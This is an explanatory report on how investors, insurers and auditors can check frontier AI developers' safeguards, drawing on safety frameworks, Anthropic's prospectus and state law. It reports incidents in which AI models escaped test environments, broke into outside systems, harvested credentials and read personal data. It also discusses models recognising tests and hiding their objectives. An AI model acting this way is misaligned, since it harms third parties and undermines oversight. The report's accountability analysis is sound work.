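# What evidence investors and auditors can obtain about AI developers' internal safeguards

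## Why promises about AI safeguards need outside evidence

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. These companies make public promises about safety. Some appear in a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangers a developer tests for and the steps it commits to take if a model crosses a threshold. Others appear in a system card, the report on tests and safeguards published with a new model. Investors, insurers and large customers risk money on these promises, usually with no evidence beyond the company's own statements.

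### What the safeguards are

A safeguard is a measure that a developer takes internally to prevent harm. Four kinds come up again and again.

A misuse filter is typically a second, smaller model that scores each request to the main model and each draft answer. If a user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen in quantity, the score exceeds a set limit and the user gets a refusal.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, need protection from theft because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its filters. One protection is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. The files are so large that stealing them under this limit would take a long time, which gives the security team a chance to notice.

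Internal monitoring covers the AI agents a developer uses itself. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A monitor records the agent's actions and either blocks suspicious ones or flags them for a person to review. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports the kind of incident a monitor has to catch. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications in an incident from October 2026.

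A release rule makes a model's launch depend on its test results. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The halt was public, but an outsider would need OpenAI's internal records to learn whether the company had held every earlier model to the same rule.

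### Why outsiders cannot see them

Much of the secrecy is legitimate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for third-party checks on frontier developers, concedes that many details should stay confidential, since a criminal who knows how a safeguard works is better placed to break it. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear threats for this reason. Some models are never released to the public, or go only to selected customers with fewer restrictions, so testing the public product may reveal nothing about them. Published material also rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

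The systems also change constantly as engineers adjust the model and the software around it and users find new uses for both. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Even complete access would not help most people, because the material takes expertise to understand. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that it cannot audit a role it lacks. Probably few investors could meet that standard with their own staff.

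Developers also benefit when people believe their safety claims. The executives who want a model out early also decide whether it is too risky to release, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this can put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off too soon. They also argue that a careful developer pays for its safeguards, while a careless rival can make the same claims for much less. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay the careful developer more, so the market ends up rewarding the cheaper promise, a problem economists call adverse selection.

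Miles Brundage, the lead author, worked at OpenAI for seven years. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that AI companies "kind of write their own rules." Brundage has an interest in this conclusion because the institute he launched in January 2026, AVERI, exists to promote outside audits, and its funders include a specialised AI insurer. But the argument holds even if no one at a developer is lying. Company staff know the systems and have a reason to describe them favourably, while independent testers without that reason usually cannot get access.

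### Who wants evidence

Venture investors, who often put very large sums into private companies, can question management before they sign. Public shareholders mostly have to rely on what the company publishes. Many of them will not have chosen the investment themselves. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that index funds and 401(k) plans, the American workplace retirement accounts, may come to hold Anthropic's shares.

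Lenders earn a fixed return however well the company does, so they care mainly about events that could stop it from paying them, such as the theft of a valuable model or a ruinous lawsuit.

Insurers have the hardest task, since they must price a disaster before it happens. Brundage and colleagues describe frontier AI risks as new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic, and note that some insurers exclude AI harms altogether. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Insurers can also be exposed indirectly. Brundage suggested to Kahn that an insurer covering a manufacturer against business interruption may want an audit of the AI model that the manufacturer's processes depend on.

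Large customers, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, want to know that the product works and has no hidden dangers. They also want legal protection. Courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in using frontier AI, and a customer that relied on a recognised independent assessment can cite it as evidence of care if something goes wrong and the case reaches court.

All of these parties want to know about their own possible losses, which is a narrower question than whether the public is safe. A lender, for example, loses nothing when a model helps a criminal hurt strangers if the developer isn't sued and doesn't lose a contract over it.

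### Who can supply it

In this report, an auditor is an outside party that uses non-public information to check a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. Several professions could fill the role, each with different training.

Financial auditors check that a company's accounts agree with its transactions. They also test internal controls, such as who may approve a payment and whether the approval left a record. These skills are useful for checking a release rule, where an auditor can find out whether the responsible committee saw the test results before the launch. But an accountant has no particular ability to judge whether a clever user could get around a misuse filter.

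Security certifiers check a company's arrangements against a published security standard. They look at access lists, system logs and plans for responding to a break-in, so their work is most relevant to protecting model weights.

Technical evaluators, such as the nonprofits METR and Transluce, measure what a model can do and try to make it misbehave. They can also attack a filter or monitor to see whether it fails. They usually have less experience checking whether a company followed its own procedures over a year.

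Government institutes do similar technical work and can add the state's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit the institutes' tests of unreleased models with finding safety problems that developers fixed before launch. This is some of the better evidence that outside checks improve safety.

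No profession on this list covers all four kinds of safeguard. Brundage told Kahn that his solution is to assemble "dream teams" from audit firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. Such people are scarce, and the companies under audit can often pay them more.

### The vocabulary of assurance

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "No employee can copy the weights without a second employee's approval." "We take security seriously" hardly qualifies. Evidence is anything that bears on whether the claim is true, such as a log, a test result or an interview. Assurance is a degree of confidence in the claim, stated by someone other than its maker and based on evidence.

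Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor makes enquiries, looks for anomalies and reports that nothing came up to suggest the claim is false. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the claim holds in all important respects. Reasonable assurance is high but never absolute, and it costs a good deal more. A reader who skims the two kinds of report can easily confuse them.

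Audits also differ in whether they test a safeguard's design or its operation. Take the rule that copying the weights requires a second approval. To test its design effectiveness, an auditor reads the rule, inspects the software behind it and judges whether it would stop an employee acting alone. To test its operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether the rule worked throughout a period. This might involve taking six months of records, picking out occasions on which someone copied the weights, and looking for the second approval each time. If engineers had used an emergency override eleven times in March, an inspection of the design on one day in June could miss this completely.

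These terms come from accountancy and fit AI only roughly. An auditor can count approvals, but it is much less clear how many attacks a filter must withstand to provide reasonable assurance that it works. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, but Krywko observes that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

### Four grades of backing

Suppose a developer promises that it monitors every AI agent working on its internal systems. How well that promise is backed can vary a great deal without any change in its wording.

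A bare statement is a promise that a company publishes in a blog post or safety framework without further backing. If the promise is false, the company risks embarrassment, but only if somebody finds out. The statement still has some use, because it gives employees, journalists and auditors a fixed wording to compare with the facts later.

A developer can be held legally liable for a promise it makes in a customer contract or in its prospectus, the document (form S-1) that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. An investor who loses money because of an important falsehood in a prospectus may be able to sue, and the SEC can act as well. This gives the company's lawyers a strong reason to check the promise, but an equally strong reason to weaken it, so that "we monitor every agent" becomes "we seek to monitor agents". There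 may also be no penalty, and any penalty would come after the damage.

An outside auditor could check a developer's monitoring independently by comparing the list of all agents that ran over six months with the monitor's logs and reporting any agent that appears in only one. The value of this check depends on who drew up the list and who chose the six months. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually give assessors access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

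Technical and structural guarantees reduce the need to trust the developer's management. Technical guarantees rely on hardware or cryptography. For example, the monitor could write to a log in which every entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one. If an outsider holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, the company cannot delete or alter an earlier entry undetected. Structural guarantees rely on law or organisation. For example, a body that management does not control might have the power to shut the agents down whenever the monitor fails.

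These grades track how hard it is for a company to break or fake a promise without consequence. A promise can be very hard to fake and still cover very little, so the grades are not a simple ranking from worthless to conclusive. The fingerprinted log, for example, proves that nobody has tampered with the recorded entries, but not that the monitor would recognise a dangerous action. An investor would learn more about that from a competent evaluator who spent a few weeks trying to get past the monitor. Similarly, a structural power gives no protection if the people who hold it never use it.

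### How the question became pressing in 2026

At the start of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had public shareholders. Anthropic disclosed on 1 June that it was moving towards a stock-market listing, and a week later OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the SEC, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in its June listing. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, and the market valued it at more than $2 trillion for part of its first day of trading, 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

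Over the same months, the companies began to promise access to outsiders. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for external auditors. In December they agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

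## Turning a safety promise into a claim that can be checked

Before looking for evidence about a safeguard, a reviewer has to determine what the developer promised. This usually means rewriting the promise so that evidence could prove it false.

Published promises are often too vague to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, the points at which a model's skills become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and eight include conditions for halting development. But OpenAI, for instance, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model above its High threshold. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that policy, the sections on safeguards mostly leave out any level of assurance. A company that cut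 a risk by 10% and one that cut it by 99% could both claim to have kept the promise.

### The parts of a checkable claim

The reviewer needs eight details. The first is the system covered, including which models, on which servers, reached through which products. The second is the threat, because a safeguard that stops a curious contractor may not stop a foreign intelligence service. The threshold includes both the point at which the safeguard becomes compulsory and the performance that counts as a pass. The control is what people or software do, and one named person should be responsible for it.

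The claim should also specify what kind of evidence the control produces, what period that evidence must cover, and what happens if the control fails. If failures have no consequences, the company has little reason to look for them.

### Protecting model weights

In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a package of safeguards Anthropic has used since May 2025. The policy summarizes the package's security measures as "a number of noteworthy security controls", a phrase that no finding could show to be false.

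On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) includes a plan from October 2024 to give staff only temporary access to model weights, after they use a hardware authentication device, give a justification and get an employee's approval. Anthropic called the plan non-binding. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) stated more definitely that "two-party controls" protect its models. This claim can be checked, because a single case of someone accessing the weights alone would refute it.

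The threat that the promise covers is harder to identify. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard, and the current policy does not lift the exclusion. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons danger came more from large numbers of users getting around the filters. But a reader who sees "two-party controls" will probably assume the company is promising to stop a rogue employee, since that is the main use of a second approval.

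A checkable version of the promise might read: "Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, no person or AI agent gained access to the weights of any Anthropic model, released or unreleased, without a second employee's approval. The head of security is responsible for this control. The evidence is the complete access log. Any breach is reported to the board within a week, and the team involved loses its access until the board restores it." The dates, the responsible person and the penalty are hypothetical, because Anthropic's policy gives none for this control.

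### Blocking misuse

For misuse, Anthropic promises filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it trained to block help with such weapons. This is a better promise because it contains a comparison. To test it, a reviewer would need to run the same attack on the old and new filters, with equally skilled attackers, the same number of hours and the same list of forbidden questions. The policy doesn't specify any of these conditions, and Anthropic adds that it cannot make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting.

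It also leaves open which traffic the filters cover. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, between May 2025 and April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. An auditor who sampled the filter's log would have found nothing wrong, because the log contained none of this traffic.

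Anthropic later had a model read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to break the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company's previous Risk Report, from February 2026, did not cover the platforms.

A checkable claim has to list every route to the model: "From 1 January to 30 June 2027, the filter scored every exchange with the listed models through the app, the developer interface, cloud partners and contractor platforms. Attackers given 500 hours found no more ways past it than past the 2025 version." The reviewer would then compare the filter's log with a separate count of all traffic.

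| Part | Protecting model weights | Blocking misuse |
|---|---|---|
| System | Missing: which models and which copies | Missing: which routes to the model |
| Threat | Opportunistic thieves; sophisticated insiders excluded since 2025 | People with basic technical training who want chemical or biological weapons |
| Threshold | Trigger stated; pass mark missing | Trigger stated; pass mark is the first filters, with no test named |
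| Control | Two-party approval, stated outside the policy | Filters, access controls and rewards for reported weaknesses |
| Responsible person | One officer for the whole policy; missing for this control | One officer for the whole policy; missing for this control |
| Evidence | Description in Risk Reports; access log missing | Description in Risk Reports; full traffic count missing |
| Period | Missing: dates | Missing: dates |
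| After a failure | Report noteworthy deviations; no duty to halt | Report noteworthy deviations; no duty to halt |

Anthropic has come closer to a checkable claim elsewhere. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal to build an internal method of finding ways past Anthropic's weapons filters that would match or beat everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The goal had a target date of 1 January 2027, a comparison to pass and a report as evidence. Anthropic marked it complete on 6 October 2026. But the comparison was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and Anthropic judged that itself.

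### Setting out a safety case

Investors usually care about more than whether one control worked. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them. A safety case has a main claim, evidence for it, and an argument for why that evidence is enough. If the main claim is that a criminal gang could not steal a model this year, the access log and the results of a staged break-in are evidence. The argument has to address what they don't cover, such as a copy of the weights on a cloud provider's servers.

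Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has this structure in its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its conclusion on eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Claim 3 is that the company has not missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and it has four supporting claims. Claim 7 is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

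With the claims laid out like this, a reviewer can suppose each one false in turn and see how much of the conclusion still holds. The reviewer can also check whether several claims rest on the same evidence. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that a model could do serious damage unnoticed and a 10% chance that it is inclined to. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But if both estimates come from tests, and the model can tell when it is being tested, both may be wrong for the same reason, and the chance of both could be 10% or higher. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

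METR challenged a case of this kind in 2026, after Anthropic argued in February that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* singled out the weakest evidence, a staff survey, and said METR did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". That criticism does not mean the risk was high, since a conclusion can be true without adequate support. An investor who paid for assurance should care both whether the conclusion is true and whether the evidence supports it.

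METR saw far more non-public data for the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What evidence a claim can have

Some claims could be proved and others never will be, however much access a reviewer gets. It saves effort to sort them early.

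A few are technically provable with hardware or cryptography, such as the claim that nobody has altered a log.

Reviewers can test claims about frequent events by sampling. For example, they can spot-check the second approvals for access to the weights, or send several thousand forbidden requests to a filter. The sample has to come from a complete list, so sampling would have failed in the contractor case because the list would have left out the contractor traffic.

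The evidence for claims about procedure is mostly records, which are most useful when the rule contains a number. The first version of Anthropic's policy, for example, required tests every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late. The delay was trivial, but anyone with the dates could have detected it. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

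The remaining claims are matters of judgement, though some look like measurements. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, progress in a normal year is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power, so a year at double the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Applying this test requires an agreed measure of overall progress, which doesn't exist.

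In early November 2026 Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 6 November Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same policy and METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Yet in the system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

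Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's direction. But several of Anthropic's stricter duties apply only when it has a "highly capable" model or is about to have one, and it's unclear whether an expectation about future models is enough to trigger them.

When a claim rests on judgement, a reviewer can still ask what the developer does when it is unsure. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. A company errs on the side of caution if it applies such safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model is Critical, and outsiders can check from records whether it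 did so.

### Escape clauses and revisions

An escape clause lets a developer relax a commitment without breaking it. The most important ones concern rivals.

Anthropic promised in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

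The remaining commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safeguards or delay. Neither commitment covers a likely situation, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to pause.

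Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is clear or strong enough, so an outsider cannot tell from public material whether a duty to delay has begun. A reviewer should ask for the dated document recording that decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. If that pause was voluntary, Anthropic can end it at any time.

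OpenAI added a clause about rivals earlier, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To check a use of this clause, a reviewer would need to know which rival system OpenAI was responding to and which requirement it relaxed.

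*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, on balance favours being honest about constraints over keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises. I think both points apply to investors too. A weaker promise that the company will keep is more useful for pricing risk, but the risk itself may be larger.

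Thresholds can also change. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" people build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said the change was meant to track the real threat better. But The Next Web reports that, by the company's own account, its models may already give significant help and do not meet the new threshold. A reviewer therefore has to tie each claim to a dated version of the policy and read the list of changes before relying on an earlier conclusion.

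OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, arguing that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The risk tiers in that document include harmful manipulation, which is closely related to persuasion, so the law may have restored what the company had removed from its voluntary policy.

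Some revisions have made checking easier. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and discloses each redaction in it. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's management, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. The Next Web noted that the trust had not yet done so when the August report came out.

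### Scoring companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed scoring guide and used it to grade 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

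A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it disclosed nothing. The scores are best read as a measure of how much an outsider can confirm without special access. In 2025, outsiders could confirm almost nothing about the security of model weights.

The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers more than the companies' own commitments. A panel of experts grades each developer on matters such as risk assessment, governance and planning for extreme risks, using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind had objected that an earlier edition did not capture all of the company's safety work. That objection is fair, but a company can address it by showing the missing work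 to an independent reviewer.

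## What investors can read and what they can demand

Until 2026, American law did not require AI developers to publish anything about their safeguards. State laws now require the largest developers to publish some safety documents, and Anthropic has published a long description of its risks for its stock-market listing, which investors can sue over. Investors can also use contracts and shareholder rights to ask for records that no developer publishes.

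### Public documents

Investors can find gaps by comparing a developer's public documents. If the safety framework requires a test and the system card reports no result for it, the developer either skipped the test or didn't publish the result, and an investor should ask which.

One of Anthropic's Risk Reports is more than 90 pages long. It covers models besides the main one under review and includes a look back at the company's progress on its safety roadmap. Missed goals are easier to spot than weak arguments, so that look back is a good place to start for the many readers who won't finish the report.

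Developers often name their outside testers. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the organisations that have evaluated its models. The names are useful because some testers publish their own findings, as METR did when it criticised Anthropic's February report. A name alone doesn't show which model the tester evaluated, for how many days, or with what access.

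### What state law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part. The Act defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the danger that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

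A developer may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An auditor or private investor can therefore ask for the full version knowing that it should exist.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot get these reports through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

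The definition of a critical incident is narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company could lose its most valuable asset without having to report it under this law. In July 2026, according to Angelo Calvello, a pension fund trustee writing in Institutional Investor, two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, so the duty to report would probably depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

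New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, with the same revenue threshold for the largest developers. It requires them to publish a safety framework and gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident to the state. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law that will also require independent audits from 2028.

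In California the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. That is trivial for a large developer. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on the revenue of $16,956 million reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk is probably a stronger deterrent, because shareholders and customers could use a proven violation in their own lawsuits.

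*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check them. Government checking is still the weaker part of this approach. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One author has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser to the report has joined OpenAI.

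### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in early November. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration effective and Anthropic priced the shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). By the time the offering closed two days later, Anthropic and some existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price (Anthropic, 2026).

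OpenAI offers nothing comparable yet. The draft it filed with the SEC in June is confidential, and the company told O'Brien that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans are probably easier to carry out as a private company. A company that files confidentially must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

The risk factors section of Anthropic's prospectus, which warns investors what could go wrong, is about 69,800 words long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares this with 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 for Meta. Before the filing, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring, and about whether safeguards could slow product releases.

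The filing is most specific about incidents. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills recounts that in one case the model found a password and used it to get administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. A court could compare these statements with the logs.

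Calvello, citing Reuters' coverage of the same tests, reports that three organisations were affected and that two of them did not know about the break-in until Anthropic told them. Investors therefore cannot count on victims to reveal this kind of failure.

Anthropic is much less specific about its safeguards. It concedes that they are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also warns that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because the models have become better at hiding their objectives or behaviour. None of the safeguard passages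 quoted in these articles contains a failure rate, a pass mark or the name of a tester.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a process for releasing models that has few fixed rules. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses whether each new model could help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict it or withhold it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps with oversight, but Sharma's account of the filing mentions no test result that would force a delay.

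Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do. The rest of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development would depend on the whole industry joining in. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, but Mills calls it "unusually candid". They can both be right, since Anthropic lists a very wide range of hazards but makes few commitments about what it would give up to avoid them.

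Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers how AI could harm shareholders but leaves out how it could harm everyone else. For example, it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. This is more a limit of the format than a fault in Anthropic's filing, because prospectuses are meant to cover risks to investors. But Chakravorti also argues that harm to the public may eventually hurt shareholders, in which case investors need to know about it too.

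The financial figures may be the most relevant to safety. According to Rijo, Anthropic has commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Mills notes that some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. These commitments make it expensive to hold back a model. Sharma suggests asking the finance chief to estimate the effects of a 90-day delay before each launch, including which computing bills would continue and how cash and executive pay would change.

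### Why a prospectus is more than a promise

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company lied or even that it was careless.

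Suppose Anthropic had falsely stated that two employees approved every access to its model weights. An investor who bought 100 shares at $83 and sold them at $60 after the truth came out could claim up to $2,300. The company would owe less if it could prove that part of the price drop had other causes, such as a decline in the whole market.

The directors and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable. They have a defence if they can prove that they investigated the company with reasonable care, which is called due diligence. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Underwriters can generally rely on an auditor's opinion for the audited accounts unless something looks wrong. For other statements, including those about safeguards, they need to have made their own enquiries. They may well have questioned the head of security and read incident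 reports, but the public doesn't see their files, and few bankers could tell whether a misuse filter works.

Courts have also let shareholders sue companies for describing a past event as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, kept reporting that its risk factors had not materially changed. An appeals court allowed a shareholder suit over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. If an AI developer writes only that its safeguards "may" be circumvented, and it later emerges that they already had been, investors have grounds to sue. This helps explain why Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been" circumvented as well as that they may be.

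Stating a claim as an opinion only partly protects a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A developer that wrote "we believe our monitoring is effective" without testing the monitor could be liable, because most investors would assume it had done so.

### Why it still proves little

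Risk factors protect the company that writes them. If a filter fails after Anthropic has warned that it might, investors will find it harder to argue that the company misled them. Adding a warning takes almost no effort, so developers have reason to write much the same text whether their safeguards are excellent or terrible. An investor who reads 69,800 words of warnings therefore learns a lot about what could go wrong but very little about how likely it is. A specific factual claim is better evidence because a false one would give investors grounds to argue that they were misled.

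The SEC does not vouch for the contents of a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. SEC staff can ask a company for missing or unclear information, but they don't inspect its data centres or test its safety filters by attacking them.

The financial auditor doesn't either. The auditor's opinion covers the annual accounts, and it did not cover Anthropic's third-quarter figures, which Rijo notes were unaudited. Once a company has been public for a while, management and usually the auditor also report on internal controls, but only those over financial reporting. An auditor might check whether one employee could record a false sale, but the opinion doesn't cover whether one employee could copy the model weights, unless a theft has affected the accounts.

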